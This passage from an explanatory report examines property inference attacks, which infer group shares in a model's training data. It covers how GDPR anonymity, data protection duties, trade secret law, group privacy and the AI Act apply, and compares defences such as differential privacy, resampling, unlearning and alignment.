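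The table applies the same reasoning to other findings, assuming that an attacker could obtain them by reasonably likely means.

| What the attacker learns | Technical name | Does it count against anonymity? |
|---|---|---|
| A fifth of the faces were women's | Property inference | No |
| Anna's photograph was in the training set | Membership inference | Yes |
| Anna wore a headscarf in her training photograph | Attribute inference | Yes |
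| What Anna's training photograph looked like | Reconstruction | Yes |
| 95% of a clinic's patients had diabetes, when the attacker knows Anna was one of them | Property inference with outside knowledge | Probably |

The case for treating detector B as personal data could be weaker if the EDPB keeps its draft requirement that an inference be liable to affect someone's rights and interests. In the draft's example, someone infers that Alex belongs to a rowing club. Learning that Anna's picture was used to train a smile detector reveals even less about her. But it could tell her that the company used her picture without permission, which concerns her rights. If a model were trained only on diabetes patients, there would be little doubt that the requirement was met, because being in the training set would reveal a person's diagnosis.

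The usual testing does not cover the last row of the table. The clinic's model might resist every attack that the Opinion lists and still reveal Anna's probable diagnosis to someone who knows she is a patient. The Opinion does tell authorities to consider additional information that an attacker may have, and the draft warns that a seemingly harmless inference may help to produce a harmful one. A developer of a medical model should therefore test for property inference too, at least where nearly all the patients might share a condition. For the smile detector, such a test would have little bearing on anonymity.

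### If the model is personal data

If detector B is personal data, the company needs a legal basis for keeping and selling it, and a customer who decides how to use it needs one too. Many would rely on legitimate interests, a basis that requires weighing the company's interests against those of the people affected. Veale and colleagues examined further consequences in 2018.

Anna could ask for access, but she would probably not receive a copy of the detector, since that could expose the other people in its training data. She might find out who had received it. A buyer that could not contact everyone in the training set might have to publish where it got the model. Veale and colleagues consider this one of the more useful results because it would help outsiders trace the trade in models.

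To erase Anna's data, the company could retrain the detector without her photograph or try to alter its existing parameters, which is difficult. Erasure would do little for someone who dislikes what a model has learned about women, because removing one record rarely changes a general pattern. Many people would have to request erasure together to change it. Under the right to object, one person might be able to stop all use of the detector, because querying it arguably uses everyone's data at once. Veale and colleagues call this result "highly problematic".

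They think it would probably be a data breach if the company sent detector B to a customer without a legal basis and someone then extracted personal data from it. Hamburg's authority would apply these rights and duties only to the training data and the system's inputs and outputs, not to a language model's stored parameters.

The question of anonymity also decides how far unlawful training taints the finished model. Suppose the company had collected all its photographs without a legal basis. The EDPB distinguishes three situations:

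- The model contains personal data and the company keeps using it. An authority decides case by case whether this use is lawful too, and the original violation counts against a claim of legitimate interests.
- Another company deploys such a model. It should have checked where the data came from and whether an authority or court had found a violation.
- The model is anonymous. The GDPR does not apply to operating it, so the earlier violation should not affect its use. The GDPR still applies to any new personal data that users enter.

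The company could therefore go on selling detector A, even though it had no right to use the photographs and the detector still reveals that a fifth of them showed women. This gives developers a strong reason to claim that their models are anonymous, but the EDPB insists that asserting it is not enough. Even if the model is anonymous, an authority can fine the company for the training and, where proportionate, order it to delete the photographs or even the model.

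Hamburg's paper goes further and holds that violations during training never affect the lawfulness of using a language model. The paper's finding that models do not store personal data is controversial, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Personal Info in AI Models Threatens Split in US, EU Approach* (2024).

A month after that report, California adopted a law, AB 1008, that departs from Hamburg's position. Under the state's amended privacy act, in force since January 2025, personal information can exist in "abstract digital formats", including AI systems that are capable of outputting personal information. A chatbot that can output someone's address clearly fits this description. Detector A does not, and Californian law also excludes aggregate figures. Detector B is harder to classify, because it outputs only a label such as "smiling" and a score. An attacker can use the score to work out that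 Anna's photograph was in the training set, but it is not obvious that this counts as the detector outputting personal information.

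## Can developers prevent the leak, and does the law require it?

Developers can usually make a group's share of the training data much harder to infer if they know in advance which group an attacker will ask about. Differential privacy, the technique experts most often recommend for protecting training data, helps little. The GDPR seldom requires developers to hide that share, except where it reveals something about identifiable people, as with the clinic where 95% of the patients had diabetes.

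### Why differential privacy misses the target

Differential privacy limits how much any one person's record can change a result. Training involves chance, so the same photographs can lead to many different smile detectors. A training method M is differentially private if, for any two training sets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible models,

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

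ε is called the privacy budget, and δ is a tiny allowance for failure. With a small budget, training is about as likely to produce a given model whether or not Anna's photograph is in the training set, so an attacker who studies the model can hardly tell whether it was included. Developers usually achieve this by limiting how far each record can move the parameters in a training step and then adding random noise.

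The share of women barely depends on any one record. Suppose the developer publishes the number of women among the 50,000 faces. Replacing one photograph changes that number by at most one, so random noise with a typical size of about 1.4 is enough to meet a privacy budget of 1. Publishing the noisy count, perhaps 10,001 instead of 10,000, satisfies differential privacy but still reveals the share of women to within a few thousandths of a percentage point.

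The definition gives groups of records some protection, but that protection weakens quickly as the group grows. Each additional record that differs multiplies the permitted ratio by e^ε. Changing a set from 20% women to 50% means replacing 15,000 photographs, so at a budget of 1 the permitted ratio is e^15,000, which is too large to rule anything out.

Suri and colleagues tested the technique on models that predict income from census records. With a budget of 1.0, the average accuracy of their KL method at inferring the share of women fell from 82.5% to 69.3%. But the attacker had trained the shadow models without noise, so they were a poor match for the target. When the attacker trained them with the same method and budget as the target, accuracy rose to 86.4%, higher than with no defence. With a much stricter budget of 0.12, the same change raised accuracy from 73.4% to 91.5%.

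The defence performs slightly better when measured by average n_leaked. Against the better-prepared attacker, the average was 2.9 records at a budget of 1.0, compared with 4.2 for undefended models, but it was 4.8 at the stricter budget. An attacker could often prepare this way, because organisations that use differential privacy tend to publish their budgets.

Naidu found a similar lack of protection with a simpler attack. Income models trained only on men were 14.3 percentage points more accurate for one sex than for the other. With differential privacy, the gap was still 13.2 to 13.8 points at privacy budgets from 1 to 5.

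Differential privacy is still a sensible defence against membership inference. It could help the developer of a smile detector that has memorised Anna's photograph, but it would not stop anyone from learning that a fifth of the faces were women's.

### Changing the mix

The most effective defence in Suri and colleagues' tests changes the training data. The developer of the smile detector can discard 30,000 of the 40,000 men's photographs (undersampling), use each woman's photograph four times (oversampling), or add altered copies of the women's photographs. The table compares how well these methods and noise-based ones work against an attacker who does not know about the defence.

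| Defence | Income predicted correctly | Attack accuracy, census | Smiles detected correctly | Attack accuracy, faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.9% | 82.5% | 91.6% | 85.3% |
| Differential privacy, budget 1.0 | 77.0% | 69.3% | not tested | not tested |
| Flipping 20% of the labels | 77.3% | 78.9% | 90.0% | 78.3% |
| Undersampling | 77.5% | 56.7% | 90.8% | 53.7% |
| Oversampling | 77.3% | 51.9% | 90.6% | 53.8% |
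| Adding altered copies | not tested | not tested | 91.7% | 61.0% |

Undersampling and oversampling nearly eliminated the leak from the smile detector and cost it about one percentage point of accuracy.

An attacker can recover part of the leak by undersampling the shadow models' training data in the same way. Doing so raised the attack's accuracy to 80.4% for the census models and 64.7% for the face models. The size of the training set may be one clue. Undersampling 50,000 photographs with 20% women leaves 20,000, whereas a set balanced from the start would still have 50,000. But a set with 20% men would also shrink to 20,000, so an attacker could infer from size alone that the data had been imbalanced, but not which group was smaller.

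Suri and colleagues also considered an attacker who knows some of the original records. Suppose the attacker knows 100 women and 100 men whose photographs the developer collected. After undersampling, the training set still contains all 100 women but only about 25 of the men. An attacker with perfect membership inference could work out the original share of women as 25 / (25 + 100) = 20%. Real membership inference was too unreliable for this, and on the faces the attacker did no better than guessing.

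A more basic limitation is that the developer has to know which property to hide. Balancing the numbers of men and women does not hide the share of people over 60. Undersampling to balance every combination of sex, age and ethnicity could leave very few photographs.

Resampling can also make a model less fair. Suri and colleagues undersampled the census data to hide the share of women, and measured the model's precision, the proportion of its positive answers that are right. Precision fell by 1% to 2% for people who were not white and stayed about the same for white people. On the X-rays, it changed by as much as 20%, rising for some groups and falling for others. The effect on the face models was negligible.

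### Noise and unlearning

Flipping training labels, such as marking some smiling faces as not smiling, gives little protection unless the developer flips so many that the model barely works. With 40% of the labels flipped, a face classifier performed its intended task only slightly better than guessing.

Stock, Wettlaufer and colleagues (2022), in *Lessons Learned*, tried to remove the information after training. In their method, property unlearning, the developer trains a meta-classifier just as an attacker would, then adjusts the finished model's parameters until the meta-classifier assigns equal probability to both candidate properties. This defeated that particular meta-classifier and reduced the models' accuracy by less than one percentage point on average.

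Stock and colleagues put models that classify handwritten digits through 15 rounds of unlearning, each against a different meta-classifier, to hide whether the training images had been noisy. Some new meta-classifiers were still right about nearly every model. Others were reliably wrong, which is no safer, because an attacker who discovers this can reverse the answers. They concluded that such properties leave traces throughout a model's parameters, so different attackers can use different traces.

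### Defences from 2026

Naidu uses the term "fair fine-tuning" for training a model further on the group that was missing from its data. The developer mixes in some of the original records so that the model retains what it learned from them, and adds a penalty that pushes it towards equalised odds, a fairness rule that requires the same true positive and false positive rates in both groups.

For income models trained only on white people, this reduced the accuracy gap between white people and others from 15.3 to 3.7 percentage points. It also lowered accuracy on white people's records from 79.7% to 71.1%. For models that predict age from a face, the gap fell only from 7.1 to 5.5 points, and for models that predict reoffending, it rose from 2.0 to 3.4 points.

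Much of the benefit seems to come from the added records rather than from the fairness penalty. For the income models trained on men, further training left a gap of 4.2 points without the penalty and 2.5 with it. A developer who has enough women's records for this could have used them from the start. In Naidu's tests, models trained on 90% men and 10% women had a gap of at most 1.6 points before any defence.

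Naidu also offers a mathematical guarantee:

advantage ≤ Δ × W

Here Δ is the largest difference between the groups in the two rates that equalised odds compares. W, which runs from 0 to 1, measures how much the two candidate populations differ in make-up. The proof limits only how differently one model answers for the two populations, but an attacker's advantage depends on how reliably they can tell two kinds of model apart. Suppose every model trained on men were one percentage point more accurate for men, and every model trained on women one point more accurate for women. The gap would be tiny, yet an attacker with enough test records could tell which group each model was trained on. The experiments measured only accuracy gaps, so they do not show whether the attacker's advantage is limited either.

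*Alignment Defends LLMs from Property Inference Attacks* describes a defence for language models that changes what a finished model writes. The developer chooses a target, such as 50% women among the patients the model invents, and has the model write many patient messages. If more than half come from women, further training favours messages from men, and vice versa. The paper tests two standard training methods. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) learns from pairs of texts in which one is marked as better. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) scores fresh batches of texts and repeats the adjustment until the share is close to the target.

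The next table shows the attacker's errors, in percentage points, for Llama-1 models trained on whole conversations between patients and doctors. An attacker who always answered "50%" would be off by 13.3 points on average. For comparison, the table also includes the effect of raising or lowering the temperature, which controls how random the output is.

| Defence | Attacker's error, counting | Attacker's error, word frequencies | Answer quality (F1, maximum 1) |
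|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 | 3.3 | 0.841 |
| Undersampling before training | 13.9 | 13.4 | 0.845 |
| Changing the temperature | 9.2 | 28.9 | 0.802 |
| DPO | 17.4 | 6.9 | 0.842 |
| GRPO | 13.6 | 8.2 | 0.841 |

Both alignment methods made the counting attack useless without harming the answers. They worked less well against the word-frequency attack, whose estimates were still clearly better than a blind guess. The frequency of the word "her", for example, still closely tracked the true share of women. The attacker in these tests used ordinary shadow models. An attacker who aligned the shadow models in the same way might do better, as happened with differential privacy.

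Protection also weakened when the attacker used prompts the developer had not trained against. The counting error was then 11.7 points with DPO and 7.6 with GRPO.

Undersampling did at least as well as alignment overall in this test, so alignment's main advantage is that it works on an existing model. Alignment with GRPO also reduced accuracy less on a set of medical calculations, where the share of correct answers fell from 37.4% to 37.0%, compared with 34.9% for undersampling. Changing the temperature is the weakest option because, as Huang and colleagues point out, it may fail against anyone who has the model's weights or knows the default setting.

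*QuanText* (September 2026) protects a collection of texts before its owner shares it. The owner lists the attributes that matter, such as topic and sentiment, and the program prepares alternative mixes of them. It picks one at random from those closest to the real mix, and a language model rewrites the texts to match it. A positive tweet about climate change may become a negative one that reuses some of the original phrases.

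The protection's strength depends on the number of alternative mixes divided by the number the program picks from. Lowering this ratio from 12 to 2 increased the attacker's error from about 1 to 10 percentage points, but the texts' combined usefulness score fell from 0.85 to 0.77. Texts generated with differential privacy protected the share less and were less useful.

*QuanText* also proves a limit on an attacker's success, assuming among other things that the language model follows its instructions perfectly. If sex is the only attribute and style reveals nothing, a ratio of 2 means that an attacker's chance of guessing the exact share can at most double. For the tweets, which have three linked attributes, the same formula gives a much looser limit, a factor of 2¹¹, or 2,048. Rewriting has another drawback, since a changed diagnosis may be harmless in a study of writing style but would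 make a patient's record false.

### Better models tend to leak more

Many of these defences hide the group's share partly by making the model perform worse. Suri and colleagues found a positive correlation (above 0.55) between how well models performed their task and how much they leaked. A model can't reveal much about a population it has learned little about. However, Hartmann and colleagues found that badly fitting models can leak more when only the mix of inputs differs.

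Stopping training early does not help. In most cases, the leak was already large after the model had trained on each photograph once, before it was good at detecting smiles. Training the model until it overfit did reduce the leak considerably, but overfitting makes membership inference easier.

Training a model to withstand small, deliberately misleading changes to its input can unexpectedly make the attack more accurate. For smile detectors, training with moderate changes raised the attack's accuracy from 85.3% to 88.3%. The attack's accuracy fell, to 58.9%, only when the changes were so strong that the detectors' own accuracy dropped to about 76%. Suri and colleagues suggest that moderate training makes a model rely more on features that really matter for its task, including some connected with sex.

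### Does a leak show that the developer used too much data?

Parisot and colleagues treat the leak from their open-mouth detectors as a breach of data minimisation, which Article 5 of the GDPR requires.

The resampling experiments suggest a way to test this argument. Suppose two developers have the same 50,000 full-face photographs, a fifth of them of women. One trains on them as they are, and an attacker can infer that proportion from the model. The other oversamples the women, and an attacker learns almost nothing about it. Both developers used every photograph and the same part of each face, so either both complied with data minimisation or neither did, and the leak cannot be used to determine which.

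Parisot and colleagues concede that cropping the photographs to the mouth might not stop the leak, since lipstick or a moustache may still be visible. They suggest repeating their experiment with photographs altered to hide sex, but have not done so.

Comparing models directly would give better evidence of excess data than a leak. The developer could train one model on full faces and another on only mouths. If the second performs equally well, the rest of the face was unnecessary, whether or not either model leaks. If it performs worse, the developer has a reason to use more of the face. The same approach works for the number of photographs. Parisot and colleagues' shadow models all reached at least 85% accuracy with 2,000 photographs each. A developer who needed no higher accuracy would have trouble justifying 50,000.

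Cropping is still worthwhile where it works, because Anna is harder to recognise from her mouth than from her face.

Some defences against property inference require more personal data. To balance a training set by ethnicity, the developer has to record each person's ethnicity, which is special category data if the people are identifiable. A developer might justify this as a way to make the model fairer, but it would be much harder to justify if the only aim were to hide a percentage that is not personal data.

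### Design, security and impact assessment

Article 25 of the GDPR, on data protection by design, requires controllers to build principles such as data minimisation into their systems from the planning stage. Article 32 requires security appropriate to the risk, including the risk that someone gains unauthorised access to personal data. Under both articles, what a controller must do depends on the state of the art, the cost, and how likely and serious the harm is.

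Articles 25 and 32 do not oblige a developer to hide the fact that a fifth of the faces were women's, because they protect personal data and that figure is not personal data. The developer may still want to keep it secret for commercial reasons. Overfitting the smile detector on purpose would help to hide it, but would also make it easier to find out whether Anna's photograph was in the training set. That is personal data, so the overfitting could itself breach both articles.

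The duties do apply if an attacker can use the group's share to learn about a known person, as with the clinic. The usual defences work poorly here. Differential privacy would help hide whether Anna's record was in the training set, but a neighbour who knows that she is a patient needs only the 95% figure. Undersampling could hide that figure, but if the clinic had 10,000 patients, only 500 would not have diabetes, so a balanced set would contain just 1,000 people. The training data would also have a far lower rate of diabetes than the clinic does. The clinic might do better to restrict who can query the model, or to avoid revealing that it supplied the data.

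They also apply in the exception that Domingo-Ferrer allows, which is federated learning where each phone's data describes one person. Under Article 32, whoever runs the training should therefore consider preventing anyone from inspecting a single phone's contribution.

Article 35 may apply more broadly. It requires an impact assessment before processing likely to pose a high risk to people's rights and freedoms, and it gives large-scale processing of health data as an example. The GDPR's preamble lists discrimination and damage to reputation as relevant risks, and a group figure can contribute to both. Huang and colleagues describe a hospital that hides its large number of HIV patients to protect them from stigma. If a model revealed that number, people might shun anyone they saw at the hospital, even if the figure alone was not personal data about any patient.

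This reading fits the hospital's own patients better than outsiders who merely belong to the same group, because Article 35's list of what an assessment must contain refers to the risks to data subjects. The article requires the controller to assess the risk and plan how to deal with it, but not necessarily to eliminate the leak. If a high risk would remain, Article 36 requires the controller to consult the data protection authority before processing the data.

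Parisot and colleagues predicted in 2021 that regulators would soon expect developers to consider property inference. They cited Council of Europe guidelines that call for assessing in advance how AI will affect human rights. Those guidelines are general, and the EDPB did not include property inference among the attacks it listed in its 2024 Opinion on AI models. A developer would therefore be unlikely to face objections for not testing an ordinary smile detector for it. For a medical model, the impact assessment is the natural place to consider property inference.

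## What other rules govern the disclosure of group composition?

A group's share of the training data can matter to a company or a community even when it is nobody's personal data. Naidu gives two examples. In the first, an online shop trains a recommender system on its surfboard sales, and a competitor infers from it whether most of the customers are young. In the second, a hospital trains a model to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. An insurer queries the model and infers whether the training records came mainly from intensive care, where patients are older and sicker, or from the emergency department, where they are younger and more varied. The insurer could use this against the people the hospital serves without identifying any of them.

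The GDPR offers little help to either the shop or the patients. Trade secret law may protect the shop, and some scholars have proposed a right to group privacy that could protect the patients. But the EU's AI Act pushes some developers to disclose more about their training data.

### Hiding in the crowd

*Group Privacy* (Taylor, Floridi and van der Sloot, 2017) collects arguments that privacy law concentrates too much on identifying individuals. Taylor writes in her chapter that anonymous data can still reveal a group even if it hides the individuals in it. A government that wants to suppress an ethnic minority or a political network may only need to know where the group is. The members can hardly object, since nobody has to tell them about an analysis of anonymous data.

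Another contributor, the human rights investigator Nathaniel Raymond, illustrates the harm with a hypothetical case. A UN agency publishes a map of the fastest-growing refugee camps but leaves out a centre for former child soldiers. An aid organisation then writes online that it helps such children in the camp with the largest influx, without naming the camp. An armed group that wants the children back can combine the two publications to find the camp, although neither names a child. Raymond calls such data "demographically identifiable information", meaning data that, alone or combined with other data, lets someone classify, identify or track a group.

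The hospital's patient mix plausibly fits that description. The share of women in the smile detector's training data fits it less well, because nobody could use the figure to find the women or treat them differently.

It is also unclear whether the group itself has a right to privacy or only its members do. Floridi compares a group to a pile of books. The pile is inflammable because each book is, but it may be too heavy to lift even though each book is light. On a moderate view, group privacy resembles inflammability and is just the sum of the members' privacy, while on a strong view it resembles weight and belongs only to the group. His example is a private funeral, where it would be odd to say that each mourner has a separate right to its privacy.

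Floridi also answers the doubt that such groups are real. He argues that whoever sorts people for a purpose creates the group, as a retailer does when it looks for all the pregnant women in Oxford, and that the group can then object to the sorting. Property inference works in much the same way, since the attacker chooses a property before testing for it. But researchers have also inferred the shares of people with wavy hair and high cheekbones. If sorting were enough to create a privacy right, people with wavy hair would have one. A workable right would need a further test, presumably one of harm.

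Some of the people harmed may not be in the training set. If the insurer raises its prices for everyone who uses the hospital, patients who arrived after the model was trained also pay more. A right that belonged only to the people whose records the hospital used would not protect these later patients.

### Who would bring the claim?

The editors concede that group privacy is hard to turn into law. Someone who analyses large datasets can create and dissolve groups instantly, and one person may belong to a thousand of them. Members also disagree about how they want to be treated. If a news site selects articles for readers it labels "male conservative sports fans", one reader may like the selection while another resents it, even though the label is correct. A group such as patients over 60 also has no equivalent of a company's board to decide what is in its interest. The research group Data-Pop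 Alliance objects that a group right protects people only if the group has legal personality and can go to court.

*The Group Right to Mutual Privacy* starts from the same difficulty and proposes treating the creation of such groups as a threat to an interest that everyone shares. This removes the need for a spokesperson, but the interest is then so broad that it is hard to say what protecting it would forbid. An absolute right against inferences about groups would rule out much of epidemiology and audits that check whether groups are missing from a dataset.

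The objection about shifting membership is weaker for training data, because the list of patients whose records the hospital used no longer changes once the model is trained. A patients' association could speak for these patients, though they would still have to find out that they were on the list.

Another objection is that discrimination law already deals with the harm. It can do so without an identified victim. In *Feryn* (2008), the CJEU held that a Belgian company director's public statement that the company would not hire immigrants could be direct discrimination, even if no rejected applicant came forward. *CHEZ* (2015) concerned a Bulgarian electricity company that mounted its meters at least six metres up in a mainly Roma district, too high for residents to read. The Court held that a shopkeeper there could rely on the ban on ethnic discrimination even though she was not Roma.

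Discrimination law covers only certain characteristics. EU law prohibits discrimination by sex and ethnic origin in services such as insurance, but its rules on age apply to employment. If an insurer charged the hospital's patients more because they were older, it might break no EU discrimination rule, although some national laws go further. Taylor and colleagues mention men with little education who live in rural areas, a combination that a company could easily target but that no list of protected characteristics includes.

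Discrimination law also regulates how the insurer uses the hospital's patient mix, but not whether the insurer may learn it. Regulating use seems right in the hospital case, since the harm comes from the higher premium. It would not protect people in the refugee camp, because a lawsuit will not deter an armed group. The case for group privacy is strongest where knowing a group's share is enough to put people in danger, and few of the group shares in the property inference experiments are of that kind.

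### Is the figure a trade secret?

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/943* (2016), usually known as the Trade Secrets Directive, protects companies and other holders of confidential business information. As LESI's *The Trade Secrets Directive* (2024) sets out, information has to meet three conditions:

- It is secret, in the sense that people who normally deal with this kind of information do not generally know it and cannot readily obtain it.
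- It has commercial value because it is secret.
- The person who lawfully controls it has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret.

Stock and colleagues describe the demographics of a company's customers as a potential trade secret. This is convincing for the surfboard shop, because a competitor could use the age profile to plan its advertising. The smile detector is a harder case, because the fact that only a fifth of the faces were women's is valuable as a secret mainly because it is embarrassing. Under the directive's preamble, however, information can be commercially valuable because disclosing it would harm a company's business interests, and customers might well abandon a product they thought was biased. On that reading, even an embarrassing figure could qualify as a trade secret.

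Whether the share of women in a training set is secret depends partly on how well property inference works. A developer who trained on CelebA has no secret, since anyone can count the women in that dataset. If the photographs are unpublished, an outsider has to train shadow models on similar data and may still get the wrong answer, so people in the industry cannot readily obtain the figure. But if a cheap tool could reliably infer it from any public model, the developer's claim to secrecy would be much weaker.

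The usual reasonable steps are confidentiality agreements and restricted access to the photographs. A court might one day also ask whether the developer tried to stop the model from leaking information about them, especially if this was easy. Stock and colleagues tested one such defence, which penalises a model during training whenever a simulated attacker infers anything other than a value chosen by the developer. The defence cut the attacker's R² from 0.63 to 0.07, where 1 means perfect estimates and 0 means estimates no better than always guessing the average. The models lost at most 0.2 percentage points of accuracy.

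### Studying a model that anyone can use

The holder of a trade secret has no monopoly on the information, because Article 3 of the directive allows competitors to discover it independently or to obtain it by observing, studying, taking apart or testing a product. The product must be either publicly available or lawfully held by someone who has no "legally valid duty" to limit what they learn from it. WIPO, the UN agency for intellectual property, notes that the directive also permits other methods that conform with honest commercial practices.

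This rule lets a carmaker buy a rival's car and dismantle it, and property inference is similar. If anyone can download the smile detector, an outsider who analyses it seems to be testing a product available to the public. An online service fits the rule's wording less well because the customer never holds a "product or object", although anyone who pays can test the service.

Many services have terms of use that forbid reverse engineering, but their effect here is unclear. In Article 3 of the EU directive, the words about a legally valid duty appear to apply only to products in someone's possession. On a literal reading, a person who tests a publicly available model therefore acquires the figure lawfully even if the terms forbid it, though the company might still sue for breach of contract. The directive's preamble suggests otherwise, since it accepts reverse engineering of a lawfully acquired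 product "except when otherwise contractually agreed".

The preamble adds that the law can limit such agreements. Under EU software law, for example, a contract cannot stop the lawful user of a program from studying how it works to determine the ideas behind it. That might help someone who has downloaded the smile detector, but probably not someone who only queries it. It is also doubtful that the share of women in the training data counts as an idea behind the program.

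The law is much clearer when someone steals the model. Article 4 prohibits unauthorised copying of files that contain a trade secret or from which someone can deduce it. A thief who copies the smile detector's parameters and infers the share of women from them breaks this rule, even though the percentage is not in the file. This legal test is close to the technical idea of leakage because it depends on what someone can deduce from the file, not on whom the information is about.

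| How the outsider studies the model | Likely position under trade secret law |
|---|---|
| Downloads a public model with no restrictive terms | Lawful |
| Queries a public service whose terms forbid reverse engineering | Unclear, but probably a breach of contract |
| Analyses a privately licensed copy after agreeing not to | Not covered by the right to study products |
| Copies the parameters without permission | Unlawful |

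Terms of use may be hard to enforce. Juarez and colleagues argue that a company cannot reliably detect their audit, because it uses a normal number of queries that look like those of ordinary customers.

### What the AI Act makes developers disclose

The AI Act sets rules for training data in high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applications, score borrowers or form part of a medical device. The data must be sufficiently representative for the system's purpose and have suitable statistical properties for the people it will be used on. Groups need not appear in equal shares, since a model for prostate cancer needs no women in its training data. The developer must also check the data for bias and describe its origin and main characteristics in technical documentation.

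None of these duties apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A company that puts the first unit of a system on the market before the relevant date can keep selling the same design afterwards without meeting the new requirements, although systems for public authorities have a separate deadline.

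Even then, the public will not normally see the documentation. It is meant to let national authorities and the bodies that certify products check compliance, and the authorities must respect trade secrets. Businesses that use a high-risk system receive instructions, which must include relevant information about the training data "when appropriate". Developers of many listed systems must also enter these instructions in a public database. A group's share could become public this way, but the Act does not require the developer to state it.

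Probably none of these duties apply to the smile detector, because the Act's preamble says that merely detecting a smile is not emotion recognition. The same program would become a high-risk system if a shop used it to infer whether customers were happy.

Separate rules apply to general-purpose models, such as large language models. Since August 2025, developers who release such a model in the EU have had to publish a summary of its training content. Developers of models that were already on the market have until August 2027. The European Commission's template covers the types of data, the main datasets and the websites that supplied the most data, but does not require the percentage of women or of any other group. A clinic that fine-tunes an existing language model on a few thousand patient conversations would not usually have to publish a summary, because under the Commission's guidelines,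 modifying a model creates this duty only if it takes a large amount of computing power.

The 2026 amendments make it easier for developers to count the members of each group in their data. A new Article 4a lets developers and users of AI systems process special category data, such as ethnic origin, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The developer must first establish that synthetic or anonymised data would not be enough, and must delete the sensitive data once the bias is corrected. The article creates no duty to look for bias in systems that are not high-risk.

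Article 4a also forbids giving the sensitive data to other parties, so a developer who relies on it cannot hand the ethnicity labels to a journalist. It gives no legal basis to an outside auditor who neither develops nor uses the system. The Act still exempts AI developed solely for scientific research, according to Osborne Clarke's marked-up text of it, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). University researchers' shadow models would therefore fall outside the Act, although data protection law would still apply to the photographs.

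### A leak or a finding?

A competitor and a journalist could send the same queries to a model and infer the same share of women in its training data. The developer would regard both results as a breach of confidentiality, while the journalist would regard hers as evidence that the developer neglected a group. Naidu develops a defence against this inference but also mentions checking for gender balance as a realistic use of it.

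Auditors such as Juarez and colleagues have good reason to want to know about the training data as well as the error rates. A developer whose product makes more mistakes about one group can reply that the task is harder for that group. That reply fails if an auditor shows that the group was missing from the data, perhaps because the developer collected nothing in poor neighbourhoods, and the remedy is then fairly obvious. But Juarez and colleagues' audit can raise false alarms, so it is better to use a flag as grounds for demanding documents than to publish it as fact.

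Defences against property inference could also mislead auditors. With the defence that Stock and colleagues tested, a company whose training data was 20% women could make an attacker infer a share of 50%, and an auditor using a similar method might report that the data was balanced. The company could say, perhaps sincerely, that it was only protecting a trade secret.

Article 5 of the Trade Secrets Directive rules out the directive's remedies against someone who exercised the right to freedom of expression, or who revealed misconduct or illegal activity to protect the public interest. A journalist who reports that a recruitment tool learned from almost no women would therefore have a strong defence, even if underrepresentation alone is not illegal. A competitor that wanted the figure for its marketing would not have that defence. But Article 5 does not protect against claims for breach of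 contract, so the company might still sue the journalist or close her account.

The two interests conflict less than they seem to, because the auditor usually wants to know who was in the training set, while the competitor wants to know who the customers are. If a developer balances the data before training, it can publish the composition of the training set without revealing much about its customers. The interests do conflict when a company trains on its customers' records without balancing them, as the surfboard shop does. In that case, an independent auditor could examine the records under a confidentiality agreement and report whether any group was badly underrepresented, without publishing the exact shares. From December 2027, the AI Act will give authorities similar access to the documentation of high-risk systems, but not to the documentation of an ordinary smile detector.
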